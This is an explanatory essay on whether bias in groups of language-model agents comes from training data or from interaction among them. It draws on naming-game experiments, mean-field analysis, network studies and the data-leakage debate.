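# Whether bias in AI systems comes from interaction among agents as well as from training data

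## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People usually trace bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system to its training data, because a model trained on lopsided text gives lopsided answers. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments on groups of AI agents, and some report a second source of bias, which is interaction among the agents. An agent is a program that chooses actions based on what it has observed. In most of these experiments, it is a language model (a system that produces text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) that has a role and a memory and interacts with other agents. These researchers claim that agents with no preference of their own can acquire one as a group.

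*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a very clean case of bias arising from interaction. The researchers first had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, choose between two arbitrary names, the letters Q and M, with no earlier rounds to go on. It chose M 5,079 times in 10,000, well within the range expected of a fair coin. They then had 24 agents running the same model play in random pairs. Both players gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they chose different ones, and their instructions didn't mention a wider group. In all forty runs of the experiment, the group settled on M. A fair coin would land on the same side forty times in a row about once in 550 billion attempts.

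The preference for M could come from the model's training, from interaction between the agents, or from both.

### How a single model comes to be biased

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a piece of text into a probability for each possible next word. Training sets these weights, starting with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word over an enormous body of mostly human-written text and the training program corrects the weights after each error. If people who write about popular butterflies mostly write about the Monarch, the model learns to give "Monarch" a high probability, and the procedure doesn't check whether another butterfly would have been as good an answer. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of example answers, and then often on judgements about which of two answers is better,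 or on rewards for answers that a program can check. Any of these steps can strengthen an existing preference or introduce a new one.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, measured bias at every training stage of Olmo-3-7B, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They gave the model 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice ("choose a random popular butterfly"), thirty times each, and counted a request as biased if more than 65% of the answers were the same. The share of biased requests rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% at the end.

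They also reworded each question as thirty everyday requests, such as which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. One version of the model answered Monarch every time to the plain question and 93% of the time to the reworded ones. It gave 42 as a random number 73% of the time when asked plainly, but 13% when the question was reworded. Preferences that held across wordings were mostly in place after pretraining, rising from 9.8% of requests then to 12.6% at the end of training. Preferences that depended on wording grew from 8.0% to 38.9%, nearly all of it during fine-tuning. So a bias that "came from training" can come from pretraining on the mass of human text or from fine-tuning.

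The later stages of training can substantially change a model's hiring decisions. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave 29 models artificial candidate profiles for 177 occupations. The fine-tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In ten models tested before and after fine-tuning, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew roughly fivefold and the disability penalty more than doubled. Human employers in earlier field experiments gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses, so the models are not reproducing employers' past behaviour on race.

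There is a catch in the before-and-after comparison. Before fine-tuning the models barely responded to qualifications either, and fine-tuning raised the weight they put on those by 235% to 352%. Part of the growth in demographic effects is probably just the model becoming able to do the task. (For disability, the penalty actually grew by less than the weight on any qualification did.)

Other work attributes more bias to pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped fine-tuning data between models and found that the pattern of their cognitive biases, meaning human-like errors of judgement, mostly followed the pretrained model. This needn't contradict the hiring result, since the two studies measured different things. For this question, "training data" has to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning data.

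### What an agent remembers

An agent's weights stay fixed while it plays the letter game, but the text it receives changes. Before each move, a program gives the agent a prompt containing the rules, a record of its last five rounds (its own letter, its partner's letter and the points), its score over those rounds, and a request for its next choice. The record is the agent's only memory, so without it the agent would be in the same position as at its first move.

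Two agents with identical weights can behave in opposite ways after different interactions. After a single round in which it chose Q and its partner chose M, the Llama agent chose M next 95.1% of the time. When those choices were reversed, it chose M next 0.5% of the time.

One can write all of this down as a table with a row for every memory the agent could have and, in each row, the probability of each choice. The table is the agent's conditional policy. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, give the number of rows. With two words, each remembered round can go four ways (two choices for the agent, two for its partner), so a memory of up to *H* rounds has

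1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4^*H* = (4^(*H*+1) − 1) / 3

possible states. For a memory of five rounds that is 1,365.

The usual test for bias uses a lone agent with an empty memory, so it measures only one of those 1,365 rows. The figure of 5,079 in 10,000 applies to that row alone. Training fixed the contents of every row, but agents in a group use many more of them, and which ones they use depends on what the other agents did. Someone could say that the preference for M was in the other 1,364 rows all along, and much of the dispute is over whether that is a fair description.

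### Three meanings of "bias"

Ashery and colleagues define bias as "an initial statistical preference for one option over an equivalent alternative". Bias in this sense is only a preference, and nobody is worse off if M beats Q. The hiring study measures unfair treatment of social groups, where the options are people and the choice has consequences for them. Bias can also mean an error that the members of a group share, as when every agent on a panel gives the same wrong answer. This third sense applies only when there is a right answer, and the choice between Q and M has none.

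Evidence of one kind of bias is not evidence of another. If a group always settles on M, we can't infer from that how its members would rank job applicants. Flint and colleagues ran the same game with pairs of words chosen because they were sensitive, such as "straight" and "gay". A group that settles on "gay" as its password has not treated anybody well or badly, even though the results look like social prejudice.

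Agents can make the same mistakes without having influenced each other. Copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) attributes unequal rates of exclusion from hiring to biases that different models have in common. If one of these models rejects an applicant, the next is likely to do the same, even if the models have no contact.

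Even when bias is meant in the social sense, results do not generalize well from one measure to another. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models showed little prejudice when the prompt named a person's race, but substantial prejudice when the person's use of African American English implied it.

### One-sided runs and one-sided groups

A group that becomes unanimous has not necessarily shown a bias, even in the weakest sense. Suppose ten people each hold one of two words, with five holding each. At every step, one person chosen at random adopts the word of another person chosen at random. The number holding the first word either stays the same or changes by one, with equal chances of rising and falling. Every run ends unanimous because this number eventually reaches 0 or 10, after which there is no different word left to copy.

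Each step is equally likely to raise or lower the count, so the average count over many runs stays at 5. A finished run can only stand at 10 or 0. If *p* is the chance of finishing at 10, then 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 5, and *p* is one half. In a hundred runs, about fifty would end each way, showing no overall preference, though an observer who saw only one run would think the group had an overwhelming preference. This is symmetry breaking, in which chance events early on push a group to one of several equivalent outcomes, so different runs can end differently.

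Collective bias is the stronger finding that the runs keep ending the same way when the agents' individual preferences do not predict that outcome. Random copying is a useful baseline because it passes on any initial lean without adding to it. If the agents start split six to four, the larger side wins 60% of the time. If the Llama agents had copied each other at random after their first choices, M should have won about twenty of the forty runs.

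Telling collective bias from symmetry breaking takes many runs. In the same game, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended on M in 26 of 40 runs, and groups of Llama-3-70B-Instruct agents, choosing between F and J, ended on F in 24 of 40. Ashery and colleagues count both as collective bias. But 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, and at least as uneven as 24 to 16 about 27% of the time. The final counts alone therefore don't distinguish either case from symmetry breaking, though they do for the result of 40 out of 40.

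### Two comparisons, and why they do not give percentages

Determining whether interaction or training causes bias in a group of agents requires two comparisons, one between groups that use the same model but interact differently, and one between groups that interact the same way but use different models.

Flint and colleagues give an example of each comparison. They extracted the full table of choice probabilities from four models and simulated groups of agents that followed those tables, after checking that the simulations closely matched the models' direct play. In the first example, a single Llama 3.1 agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" leans towards "straight", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". The weights, rules and memory length are the same, and only the number of players differs. In the second, groups of 24 choose between "her" and "his". Groups built from Alibaba's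 Qwen QwQ-32B or Microsoft's Phi-4 favour "her", while groups built from OpenAI's GPT-4o or from Llama favour "his", although the four models have nearly the same preference when tested alone.

The second result is limited evidence about training data because the four models differ in size and design as well as in what they learned from. Swapping one for another shows that the model matters, but not which of these differences is responsible. Ashery and colleagues ran a closer test that kept the design and removed a stage of training, using a version of Llama 3.1 that had been through pretraining only. The model initially chose almost evenly between two random character strings, but by the second interaction it leaned 63% to 37%. Fine-tuning therefore isn't needed for the effect, though pretraining might be.

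Both comparisons show a difference, but there is generally no way to say how much of a group's bias is due to each source, such as 70% to training and 30% to interaction. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), as part of a dispute about genes and environment. He used the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count the bricks to work out each man's share. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to divide the wall between them.

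The standard statistical way around this is to divide up the *variation* instead, by measuring how much of the difference between cases is associated with each factor. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which cases are in the sample. To illustrate, the following invented round numbers, loosely modelled on "her" and "his", give the percentage of trials that end on "her".

| | Alone | In a group |
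|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 100 |
| Model B | 50 | 0 |

Averaged over the two models, the figure is 50 both alone and in a group, so the usual calculation attributes none of the variation to grouping. It attributes half to the model, because A averages 75 and B averages 25, and half to a joint term for effects that the two factors have only in combination. Yet there would be no variation without grouping, because the models behave identically alone. If a study covers only groups, the model accounts for 100% of the differences, and if it covers only model A, grouping does. All of these figures are calculated correctly, but they describe different samples, so none of them is *the* contribution of training.

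The exception would be if moving from solitary to group play shifted every model by the same amount in the same direction. The two effects would then add, and researchers could state the size of each regardless of the sample. Lewontin allows for this but thinks people assume it far too readily. The "her" and "his" result suggests that the effects don't simply add here, since models that start from nearly the same place move in opposite directions. Lewontin would have researchers look at the table of what happens under each combination of causes, which biologists call a norm of reaction when the causes are genes and environments. The table is also more useful in practice, because it shows what would change if a developer retrained the model or rearranged the group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, much of the later philosophical argument over measuring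 genetic influence starts from his paper.

Researchers who agree on all this can still disagree about how training data and interaction combine to produce bias. Ashery and colleagues hold that agents develop new biases as they coordinate, and that testing agents one at a time does not easily reveal them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) reply in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that training data may explain the results, because the models could be reproducing text about games of this kind. A third view is that interaction selects some of the tendencies left by training and amplifies them until the whole group shares them.

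## The view that interaction produces biases of its own

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli think that a group of agents can acquire a bias that none of its members has. In Quadir's May 2025 press release for City St George's, University of London, Baronchelli said, "Bias doesn't always come from within." The evidence comes from the letter game, which is simple enough that one can follow the bias from the first choice to the last.

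### The naming game

The letter game is a version of the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995 to study how a population could come to share words when nobody chooses them for the group. In the standard mathematical version, each agent keeps a list of words. A random speaker says a word from its list to a random hearer. If the hearer's list contains the word, both agents delete all their other words. If it doesn't, the hearer adds the word. Populations that follow these rules end up with a single word, and because the rules treat all words alike, each word has the same chance of becoming the shared one. Human volunteers have also converged on shared names in laboratory versions of the game.

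Ashery and colleagues replaced the written rules with language models. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (the 70-billion-parameter versions) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a pool of ten letters in the main experiment and two letters to trace the source of the bias. The program shuffled the list of letters for each player at each interaction, so no letter could gain from consistently coming first.

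The prompt describes the game in the third person, and the model must choose a letter for "Player 1", whose stated aim is to earn as many points as possible. The prompt offers no reward for agreement across the group. It describes 100 rounds with a single "Player 2", so an agent's five remembered rounds appear to be with the same partner, although they usually involved several agents. The model must name its letter before giving reasons, so its written reasoning can't influence the choice.

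### Which letter wins

With ten letters to choose from and no history, two agents matched about one time in ten. Matches then became more common, with several letters in wide use for a while, until the whole group settled on one. This happened by the fifteenth population round for every model except Llama 2, which was slower. (A population round has as many interactions as there are agents, so each agent plays about twice.) Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

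Bias shows in which letter a group settles on. When the agents can choose from the full alphabet, their individual preference explains the result, since lone Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly pick A and groups of them also settle on A.

The researchers then used ten letters that did not include A. Lone Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents still had measurable preferences among these letters, but the researchers detected no preferences in lone Claude and Llama 2 agents. For all four models, groups still favoured some letters over others, including letters that lone agents had been less likely to choose. This is suggestive, but the researchers had only 27 runs for Claude and 20 for Llama 2, which is few for ten letters.

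In the two-letter game, which is a clearer test, Llama 2 agents chose between Q and M almost evenly when alone, yet 36 of their 40 groups settled on M. Forty flips of a fair coin would split that unevenly about once in five million attempts. Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less than half the time when alone (2,435 times in 5,000), yet all 40 of their groups settled on it. Llama 3 groups were just as one-sided with some other pairs, always choosing X over Y and Alice over Bob. The groups' bias also appeared with pairs of random six-character strings and under two rewritten prompts.

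### Tracing the preference for M

Ashery and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the first three choices of a Llama 3.1 agent. With an empty memory, the agent chose M with probability 0.508. After one round, it could have any of four memories, because it and its partner could each have chosen either letter. If both had chosen the same letter, the agent kept it 99.4% of the time. If they had chosen different letters, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. Averaged over the four memories, the probability of choosing M was 0.487, a very slight lean towards Q.

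Two rounds could produce sixteen memories, but only eight are common because the agent's first round nearly always determined its second choice. The table below pairs each of these with its mirror image, which swaps every Q and M. In each round, the agent's letter comes first and its partner's second. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both probability columns.

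| History | Chance of M next | Mirror-image history | Chance of Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q–M, then M–M | 1.000 | M–Q, then Q–Q | 0.996 |
| M–M, then M–M | 0.999 | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 0.989 |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 0.936 | M–M, then M–Q | 0.841 |
| M–Q, then Q–M | 0.848 | Q–M, then M–Q | 0.451 |

M does better in every row. Averaged over the eight memories, the probability of choosing M is 0.563, and nearly four-fifths of the excess over one half comes from the last row. In both of that row's histories, the agent failed to match its partner, switched to the partner's letter, and failed again because the partner had switched too. The agent then copied the letter it had just seen 84.8% of the time if it was M, but only 45.1% of the time if it was Q.

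It makes some sense that the asymmetry is largest there. After two misses of this kind, the record gives no reason to prefer either letter. The agent should stay if its partner is going to switch again, and switch if its partner is going to stay. When a model has no useful evidence about what to do, a preference unrelated to the game can have more influence on its choice. This is my inference from the table, and the researchers did not test it.

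Repeated play then strengthens the preference for M. If agents choose M with probability 0.563, two of them match on M about 32% of the time and on Q about 19% of the time, a ratio of about five to three. Agents almost always keep a letter that has just worked, so more of them start the next round on M, and the ratio grows again. They are also slightly more likely to keep M than Q. After two matches in a row, the agent abandoned Q 1.1% of the time and M only 0.1% of the time. The researchers consider 0.563 conservative because in a real game some agents have played more rounds than others and pass on a stronger preference.

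After the second choice the agent leaned towards Q, so anyone who stopped there would have predicted the wrong winner. This is the paper's strongest support for the view that interaction matters, because the winner depends on which memories come up as the game goes on, and one can't learn that from the first two choices.

### Overturning a convention

A group might settle on M only because M gets ahead early. If so, agreement on Q should be as hard to overturn as agreement on M. To test this, Ashery and colleagues started groups in complete agreement on one letter, with every agent's memory full of successful matches on it. They then added a committed minority of agents that always choose the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that could convert everyone else. The table gives that number for each model.

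| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In the three Llama models, M was harder to displace than Q. Llama 3.1 groups drifted from Q to M without any committed agents. Claude groups gave up either letter equally easily, which fits the weak evidence that they had a collective bias (26 of 40 runs settled on M). The threshold is between 10% and 40% of the population in mathematical models of the naming game and was 25% in an experiment with human groups, so the range of 2% to 67% for language models is unusually wide. The numbers aren't perfectly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had a memory of three rounds instead of five and were tested in only three trials per condition instead of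 ten.

Every agent here starts with a full memory, so a slight preference in first choices made with an empty memory can't explain why one letter is so much more secure than the other.

### Extracting the whole policy

Forty runs of 24 agents require thousands of calls to a language model, which limits how many games researchers can play. Flint and colleagues avoided the calls by writing out all 1,365 memories an agent could have, giving each to the model once as a prompt, and storing the probability of each answer. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score before it produces anything. Taking just the scores *w* for the two allowed words, the probability of "her" rather than "his" is

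*P*(her) = e^(*w*_her / *T*) / (e^(*w*_her / *T*) + e^(*w*_his / *T*))

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. The researchers used 0.5. At that value, a preference that would be 60 to 40 at a temperature of 1 becomes about 69 to 31, so the setting sharpens any lean the model has. They report that their results hold at other temperatures.

A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the stored table and draws a word with the probability listed there. The program then adds the new round to the agent's memory, dropping the oldest round if the memory already held five. For Phi-4, the researchers compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 actual answers for each of 64 three-round memories. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5% level, and about three would be expected to do so by chance.

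The table describes a model under one prompt. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues warn in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) that any choice of wording can bias how a listening agent responds. They also cite parallel work in which rewording the prompt changed the size of effects but left the overall behaviour similar.

With the tables in hand, Flint and colleagues ran each game 1,000 times, using eleven pairs of words from a collection that other researchers had built to measure stereotypes. In groups of 24, they found three patterns, each of which appeared in both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o:

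- Amplification: lone agents already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups leaned further.
- Bias from neutrality: lone agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- Reversal: lone agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", and groups favoured "gay".

For each word pair, Llama groups settled on the same word almost every time, while GPT-4o groups only mildly favored one word. Phi-4 groups came closest to what the standard naming game predicts for agents with a fixed preference, though they differed strongly from that prediction for five of the eleven pairs.

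### Why larger groups are more predictable

In groups of language models, the size of the group affects how often a word wins, unlike in the random-copying example, where a word that starts with 60% of the agents wins 60% of the time in a group of ten or of ten thousand. When Flint and colleagues increased the size of a group of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and then 100%. The same thing happened with the other models and word pairs. Above some size, every group that reached agreement agreed on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

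This is because luck averages out in a large group. If 24 agents each choose between two words at random, the number choosing the first typically differs from half by about 2.4 agents, or 10% of the group. Among 10,000 agents, it differs by about 50, or 0.5%. A weak but steady bias towards one word is therefore easily lost among 24 agents but decides the outcome among 10,000.

Once a group is large enough to ignore luck altogether, one can replace the simulation with an equation. Number the possible memories and let *x*ₖ be the share of agents that currently have memory *k*. Flint and colleagues show that these shares change according to

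d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

They call this a mean-field equation, because each agent in effect plays against the average of the whole population. In one unit of time, each agent has one interaction on average.

The left side is the rate at which the share of agents with memory *k* grows. The term −*x*ₖ accounts for agents leaving that group, because the program updates an agent's memory whenever the agent plays a round. The double sum accounts for agents joining the group, over every combination of memories *i* and *j*. The chance that a random agent has memory *i* and its partner has memory *j* is *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that a round between them leaves the first agent with memory *k*.

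The stored table supplies every *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*). If *q*(*i*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* says "her", then the agent says "her" and its partner, with memory *j*, says "his" with probability *q*(*i*)(1 − *q*(*j*)). This is the probability that the agent moves to the memory formed by adding that round to *i*. The round can go four ways, each leading to a different memory, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is zero for every other memory *k*.

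If every agent remembers only "her" and always repeats it, each one leaves its memory state and immediately returns to it, so the number of agents in each state stays the same. The same is true of "his". Such a consensus is stable if small deviations from it die away, and unstable if they grow. Near a consensus, a small deviation changes roughly in proportion to e^(*λt*), where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the equation's linear approximation and can be calculated from the table. The consensus is stable if *λ* is negative.

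For Llama 3.1, *λ* is 0.255 at a consensus on "straight" and −0.060 at a consensus on "gay", so a small departure from "straight" grows by about 29% each time the average agent plays, while one from "gay" shrinks by about 6%. As a result, a large Llama group can't stay on "straight" even if it starts there. For "less" and "more", both values are positive, so neither consensus can last, and large Llama groups keep using both words indefinitely.

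The equation also helps explain why groups of different models disagree on "her" and "his". Both consensuses are stable for all four models, so a group of any of them could keep either word if it came close enough to agreeing on it. Which word a group settles on depends on which basin of attraction it starts in, meaning the set of starting points that lead to a given consensus. When every memory starts empty, Qwen and Phi-4 are in the basin of "her", while GPT-4o and Llama are in the basin of "his".

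### What "unbiased" has established

The easiest objection is that the agents may have been slightly biased all along and the group only magnified that bias. A test can fail to detect a small preference. Llama 3.1 chose M 5,079 times in 10,000, which is compatible with a true probability of about 49.8% to 51.8%. In Ashery and colleagues' own simulations of the standard naming game, a modest preference is enough to bring a whole group to one word if it acts every time an agent has both words to choose from.

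I don't think this works as a general explanation. In a group of 24 agents, a preference of 0.8 percentage points gives M about 0.2 extra agents at the first choice, while chance typically shifts the count by 2.4, so the preference would hardly ever decide the result. The simulations varied the preference in steps of five percentage points, and the letter tests would probably have detected a preference that large. If lone Llama 3 agents had any hidden preference, it was probably for Q, but their groups always chose M.

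Flint and colleagues' method removes most of the remaining doubt, because they read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from a sample. They counted an agent as neutral only if the probabilities for its first choice were within roughly 0.7 percentage points of even, and some groups of neutral agents still had a collective bias. A hidden first preference is even less able to explain reversal, in which the group prefers the option its agents initially disfavored, because magnifying a preference for "straight" can't produce a group that prefers "gay".

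A better objection concerns the other 1,364 memories. Suppose an agent's table were symmetric, so that swapping Q and M in any history also swapped the probabilities of choosing them. Any run of the game would then be exactly as likely as the same run with every Q and M swapped, and the group would be as likely to end on M as on Q. It could have no collective bias, whatever its size and however the program paired the agents.

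So whenever a group of identical agents has a collective bias, the table they share must have been lopsided somewhere before any two agents met. In these experiments, "unbiased individual" means that one entry in the table is balanced, and the result of the group game proves that other entries are not.

Ashery and colleagues report the asymmetry between mirror-image memories themselves, and they define individual bias as an *initial* preference, which makes their claim true as stated. But some of their evidence seems to show an ordinary preference of a single model that doesn't appear when the memory is empty. They tested Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning by writing out the possible memories and reading off the model's probabilities, with no group involved. The model favoured the same string after all four one-round memories, even when both players had just won with the other string, and after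 14 of the 16 two-round memories.

In the same press release, Flint Ashery said of the agents that "what they do together can't be reduced to what they do alone". His later work with Flint and colleagues' method counts against this claim if it is taken literally. The researchers questioned each model alone, and the resulting table and the rules for pairing agents were enough to reproduce what groups do.

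In practice, though, the reduction often can't be carried out. With ten words instead of two, a five-round memory has about ten billion possible states, too many to test a model on one by one. Even with the complete two-word table, one can't tell which word will win without working out which memories the agents will actually have. Llama's table is the same for a group of four as for a group of six, but only the larger group favours "gay". Interaction affects the outcome by determining how much each part of the table counts.

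The experiments support the claim that a developer who tests a model with an empty memory can miss a bias that groups of that model will reliably have, and can even get its direction wrong. This claim is narrower than Baronchelli's slogan. The experiments don't show that interaction can create a bias among agents whose behaviour was even-handed throughout, and the symmetry argument rules that out for identical agents. Why the tables are lopsided is a separate question, and one possible answer is Barrie and Törnberg's suggestion that the models have read about such games.

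### Networks, mixed groups and newer models

All seven models in these two studies date from 2023 to early 2025, and developers have since replaced them, some several times. Work published in 2026 extends the experiments, but most of it doesn't repeat the comparison between lone agents and groups on current models.

The finding that agents converge holds up well. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that reached agreement did so faster than the standard naming game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions. The fastest model was 28 times quicker. The slowest, Qwen2.5-7B, was twice as quick but reached agreement in only two of three runs. In another run from the same paper, six committed agents out of 24 overturned a convention within 162 interactions. That proportion matches the 25% threshold found in human groups,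 but the result comes from one run of one model, which the researchers picked as an illustration because it converges.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), the most informative follow-up, keeps the old models but changes which agents can meet. It takes the four stored tables and places between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks where each agent can play only with its neighbours, then compares these with groups in which any two agents can play. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every kind of network. For those combinations, the table determines which word usually wins, almost regardless of how the agents are connected.

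Both exceptions involve GPT-4o. When agents could meet anyone, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more agents. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. The model, the table, the words and the number of agents were the same, so the winner changed because the agents met different partners. The effect gets stronger as the group grows, so it can't be due to luck. Only two of the 42 cases were exceptions, but they are the cleanest evidence so far that the pattern of interaction can decide the direction of a bias.

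Another of their experiments tested which feature of the network leads agents to agree. Large Llama groups that mixed freely never agreed on either "young" or "old". Every group agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours, but none did when those neighbours were reshuffled before each interaction. Agreement depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly, which lets neighbouring agents build up similar memories.

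Passaro and colleagues also measured how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention on a network where a few agents, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest. The median share needed was 3% when the committed agents were hubs, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. As in the earlier work, the word that groups tend to settle on was usually harder to overturn.

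One of their findings seems to conflict with the mean-field results. Llama groups that mix freely and start in agreement on "short" switch to "tall" without any committed agents, although Flint and colleagues calculated that a consensus on "short" is weakly stable (*λ* is −0.071). The calculation assumes that agents who remember only one word always repeat it. The stored probability of repeating it may be slightly below 1, and occasional departures could then be enough to undo a weakly stable consensus, but neither paper settles this.

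Real systems often combine several models, but the original studies gave every agent in a group the same one. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models from one developer's family in equal numbers, for example Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent's memory began with twenty copies of a meaningless five-letter label assigned to its model. Across seven families, including GPT-5 and Gemini, the most capable model's label won most often. In groups with only two models, the stronger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, none had a clear advantage, and their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time.

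The symmetry argument doesn't apply to these groups, because the agents are not identical. Even if each model were unbiased between labels, the group would still lean towards one of them as long as some models kept their labels more consistently than others. Minegishi and colleagues explain their result this way, saying that stronger models follow the majority of their own memory more consistently. But the researchers supplied the starting labels, so the result shows a bias in which model's label the group adopts. It doesn't show that groups favour one label over another when no model starts with either.

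Newer evidence is less favourable to collective bias. Minegishi and colleagues also ran groups made up only of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with empty memories, and different runs ended on different labels, which they attribute to chance. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes the same symmetry breaking in groups of 24 GPT-4o agents choosing among three labels. Neither game rewards matching, and both differ from the letter game in other ways, so these results don't contradict the earlier ones. They do suggest that not every group of language models will have a strong collective bias, and that such a bias may depend on the prompt and the words as much as on interaction.

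## The view that the training data explain these results

The models' training data may have described coordination games, in which players gain by making the same choice, and the models may be reproducing the behaviour described. Barrie and Törnberg, of New York University and the University of Amsterdam, raised this objection in May 2025, the same month *Science Advances* published the letter game. They call the groups' behaviour "observationally equivalent" to data leakage, which happens when a model reproduces a result because its training data described the experiment. Leakage and interaction among agents both predict that a group will settle on one letter, so that result doesn't favour either explanation.

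### What the models know about the game

Barrie and Törnberg argue that a model has learned from its training data to recognise a coordination game from the payoffs, to repeat a choice that has just produced a match, and to predict that such games end in agreement. An agent that had learned this would play much as the agents in the letter game did. Ashery and colleagues also ran the game with nonsense strings, but Barrie and Törnberg doubt that this disguises the game, because the payoffs stay the same.

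To test models' knowledge of the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules without any history of play. They asked each model ten times whether the setup resembled a theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". GPT-4.1 then marked every answer yes or no on the three points and quoted a supporting passage, and Barrie and Törnberg checked the marks by hand against those passages. Most models did well on all three questions, though less well on how the game would converge. GPT-4.1, which was also one of the 14, described a repeated coordination game, advised repeating a winning choice and predicted rapid agreement on a single action. It didn't specifically identify the game as the naming game.

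The models' answers to Barrie and Törnberg's questions are weaker evidence of recall than they seem. The first question invites the model to name a theory, and Barrie and Törnberg didn't ask the same questions about an unfamiliar game for comparison. A model could also work out the best move after a success from the payoffs stated in the prompt, without having read about the game. The 14 models tested included Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not Llama 2 or Llama 3.1, the other two models in the original experiments.

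### Whether recall can explain agreement

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who designed the letter game, responded within months in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. The models always answered that the game had two players, which is unsurprising because the prompt describes 100 rounds with "Player 2". A model that predicted global convergence was therefore predicting that two players would settle on the same choice, and the marking instructions given to GPT-4.1 didn't separate this from a prediction about a population. So Barrie and Törnberg's test didn't measure whether models know how large groups reach agreement.

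Their reply also uses the models' advice as evidence against the critique. GPT-4.1's advice was that rational players "lock in" to their first successful choice and keep it for the remaining rounds. If all 24 agents did this, some early pairs would fix on Q and others on M, and the group would stay divided. The agents must be doing something else. In the choices recorded for Llama 3.1, for instance, an agent that had just matched on Q usually moved to M if its next partner chose M.

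This shows that a model's stated strategy can differ from the one it plays, but the strategy it plays could still come at least partly from its training data. Barrie and Törnberg asked only about the move after a success, and "copy your partner after a miss" is ordinary advice that a model could have learned from many kinds of text.

Even if the models learned every move from textbooks, the group's agreement would still be emergent in the sense that Flint Ashery and colleagues intend, which is that local interactions produce coordination across a population without any central institution. Agents in the standard naming game follow rules that a programmer wrote, yet researchers still call their agreement emergent. It shouldn't matter whether an agent's rule came from a programmer or a book, because the agents still have to get from many separate pairwise agreements to one that the whole group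 shares.

Leakage is more damaging to the claim that language models organise themselves as people do, for which Barrie and Törnberg most want evidence. If a model plays like a person because its training data described how people played in earlier experiments, its behaviour isn't independent evidence about people. They acknowledge that leakage also affects human participants, citing research in which economics students reached the textbook outcome of a game more often than others did.

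Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage can spoil some experiments. In informal trials in early 2024, they tried the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. The researchers say they picked a coordination game partly for this reason, since a model can't learn from the literature on such games which of several equivalent words will win.

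### Whether recall can explain the preference for M

That last point is the best reply to the critique, and it supports the finding of collective bias rather than the finding of convergence. A model can learn from a textbook that players will agree, but the textbook gives no reason for them to agree on M. Barrie and Törnberg hardly discuss this result. They mention bias once, when they list the precautions that Ashery and colleagues took against a preference for particular letters.

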